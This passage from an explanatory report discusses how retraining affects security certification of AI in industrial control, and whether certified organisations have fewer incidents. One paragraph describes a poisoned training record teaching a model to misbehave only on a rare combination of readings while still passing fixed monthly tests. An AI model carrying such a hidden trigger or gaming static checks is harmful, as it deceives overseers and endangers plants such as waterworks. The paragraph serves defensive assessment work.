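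### What retraining does to a certificate

An ordinary patch changes a few lines of a program, and an engineer can usually tell which functions they affect. Retraining changes nearly all of a model's weights at once, so nobody can tell which parts of the old evaluation still apply.

If the supplier changes only the weights, much of the evidence remains valid. The controller's logins, permissions, logs and signature checks do not change, so their test results under Part 4-2 still hold. Certificates for the supplier's development process and for ISO/IEC 42001 also remain valid. However, the evidence from poisoning, adversarial and confidentiality tests lapses, as does the count of failure-free tests behind any safety claim. If the waterworks' supplier retrains every month and an outside body visits once a year, that body will have tested at most one of the twelve versions the plant ran.

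The supplier could freeze the model between assessments, but that may leave a known weakness in place for months. Alternatively, the assessor can examine the retraining procedure along with the model. The supplier then fixes in advance which data may enter the training set, which tests each new version must pass and what happens if it fails. The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after their sale. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment, if the supplier determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

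This makes monthly retraining workable, but it shifts most of the trust to the automatic tests. Those tests are fixed, so they have the weakness that Nasr and colleagues exposed. If a poisoned record taught the model to misbehave only on a rare combination of readings, the model would probably still pass every month. The supplier therefore needs to add new attacks to the tests regularly, and an outside tester should sometimes pick a version to test without warning.

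### Do certified organisations have fewer incidents?

There is little evidence on whether the standards in this field work. No good study seems to compare plants that use certified IEC 62443 products with similar plants that don't. ISO/IEC 42001 is barely three years old, and for most of that time few companies were certified. Companies also prefer not to disclose incidents, particularly in industrial control, so researchers have little data.

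The best-known figure comes from ordinary IT security. The British government reports that organisations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, its basic certification scheme, make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. The controls (updates, firewalls, access limits and so on) very likely explain some of the difference. But careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, and they would probably have had fewer incidents anyway. The figure also concerns common attacks on office computers, which are very different from a skilled group's attack on a chlorine pump.

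A company can pass a security assessment and still be breached soon afterwards. The American retailer Target passed its assessment under the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. Before the end of the year, attackers had used a refrigeration contractor's login to get in and steal about 40 million card numbers. Like the firewall rule that somebody at the waterworks added one weekend, this case shows how little a yearly assessment reveals about security on a particular day. It doesn't prove that the assessment was useless, since nobody knows how many attacks the required controls had stopped.

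The Cyber Resilience Act may lead to better data. Since September 2026 it has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the security of their products. If the authorities publish enough of this data, researchers could compare certified controllers with uncertified ones of the same type and age, though they would still have to allow for popular products attracting more attackers.
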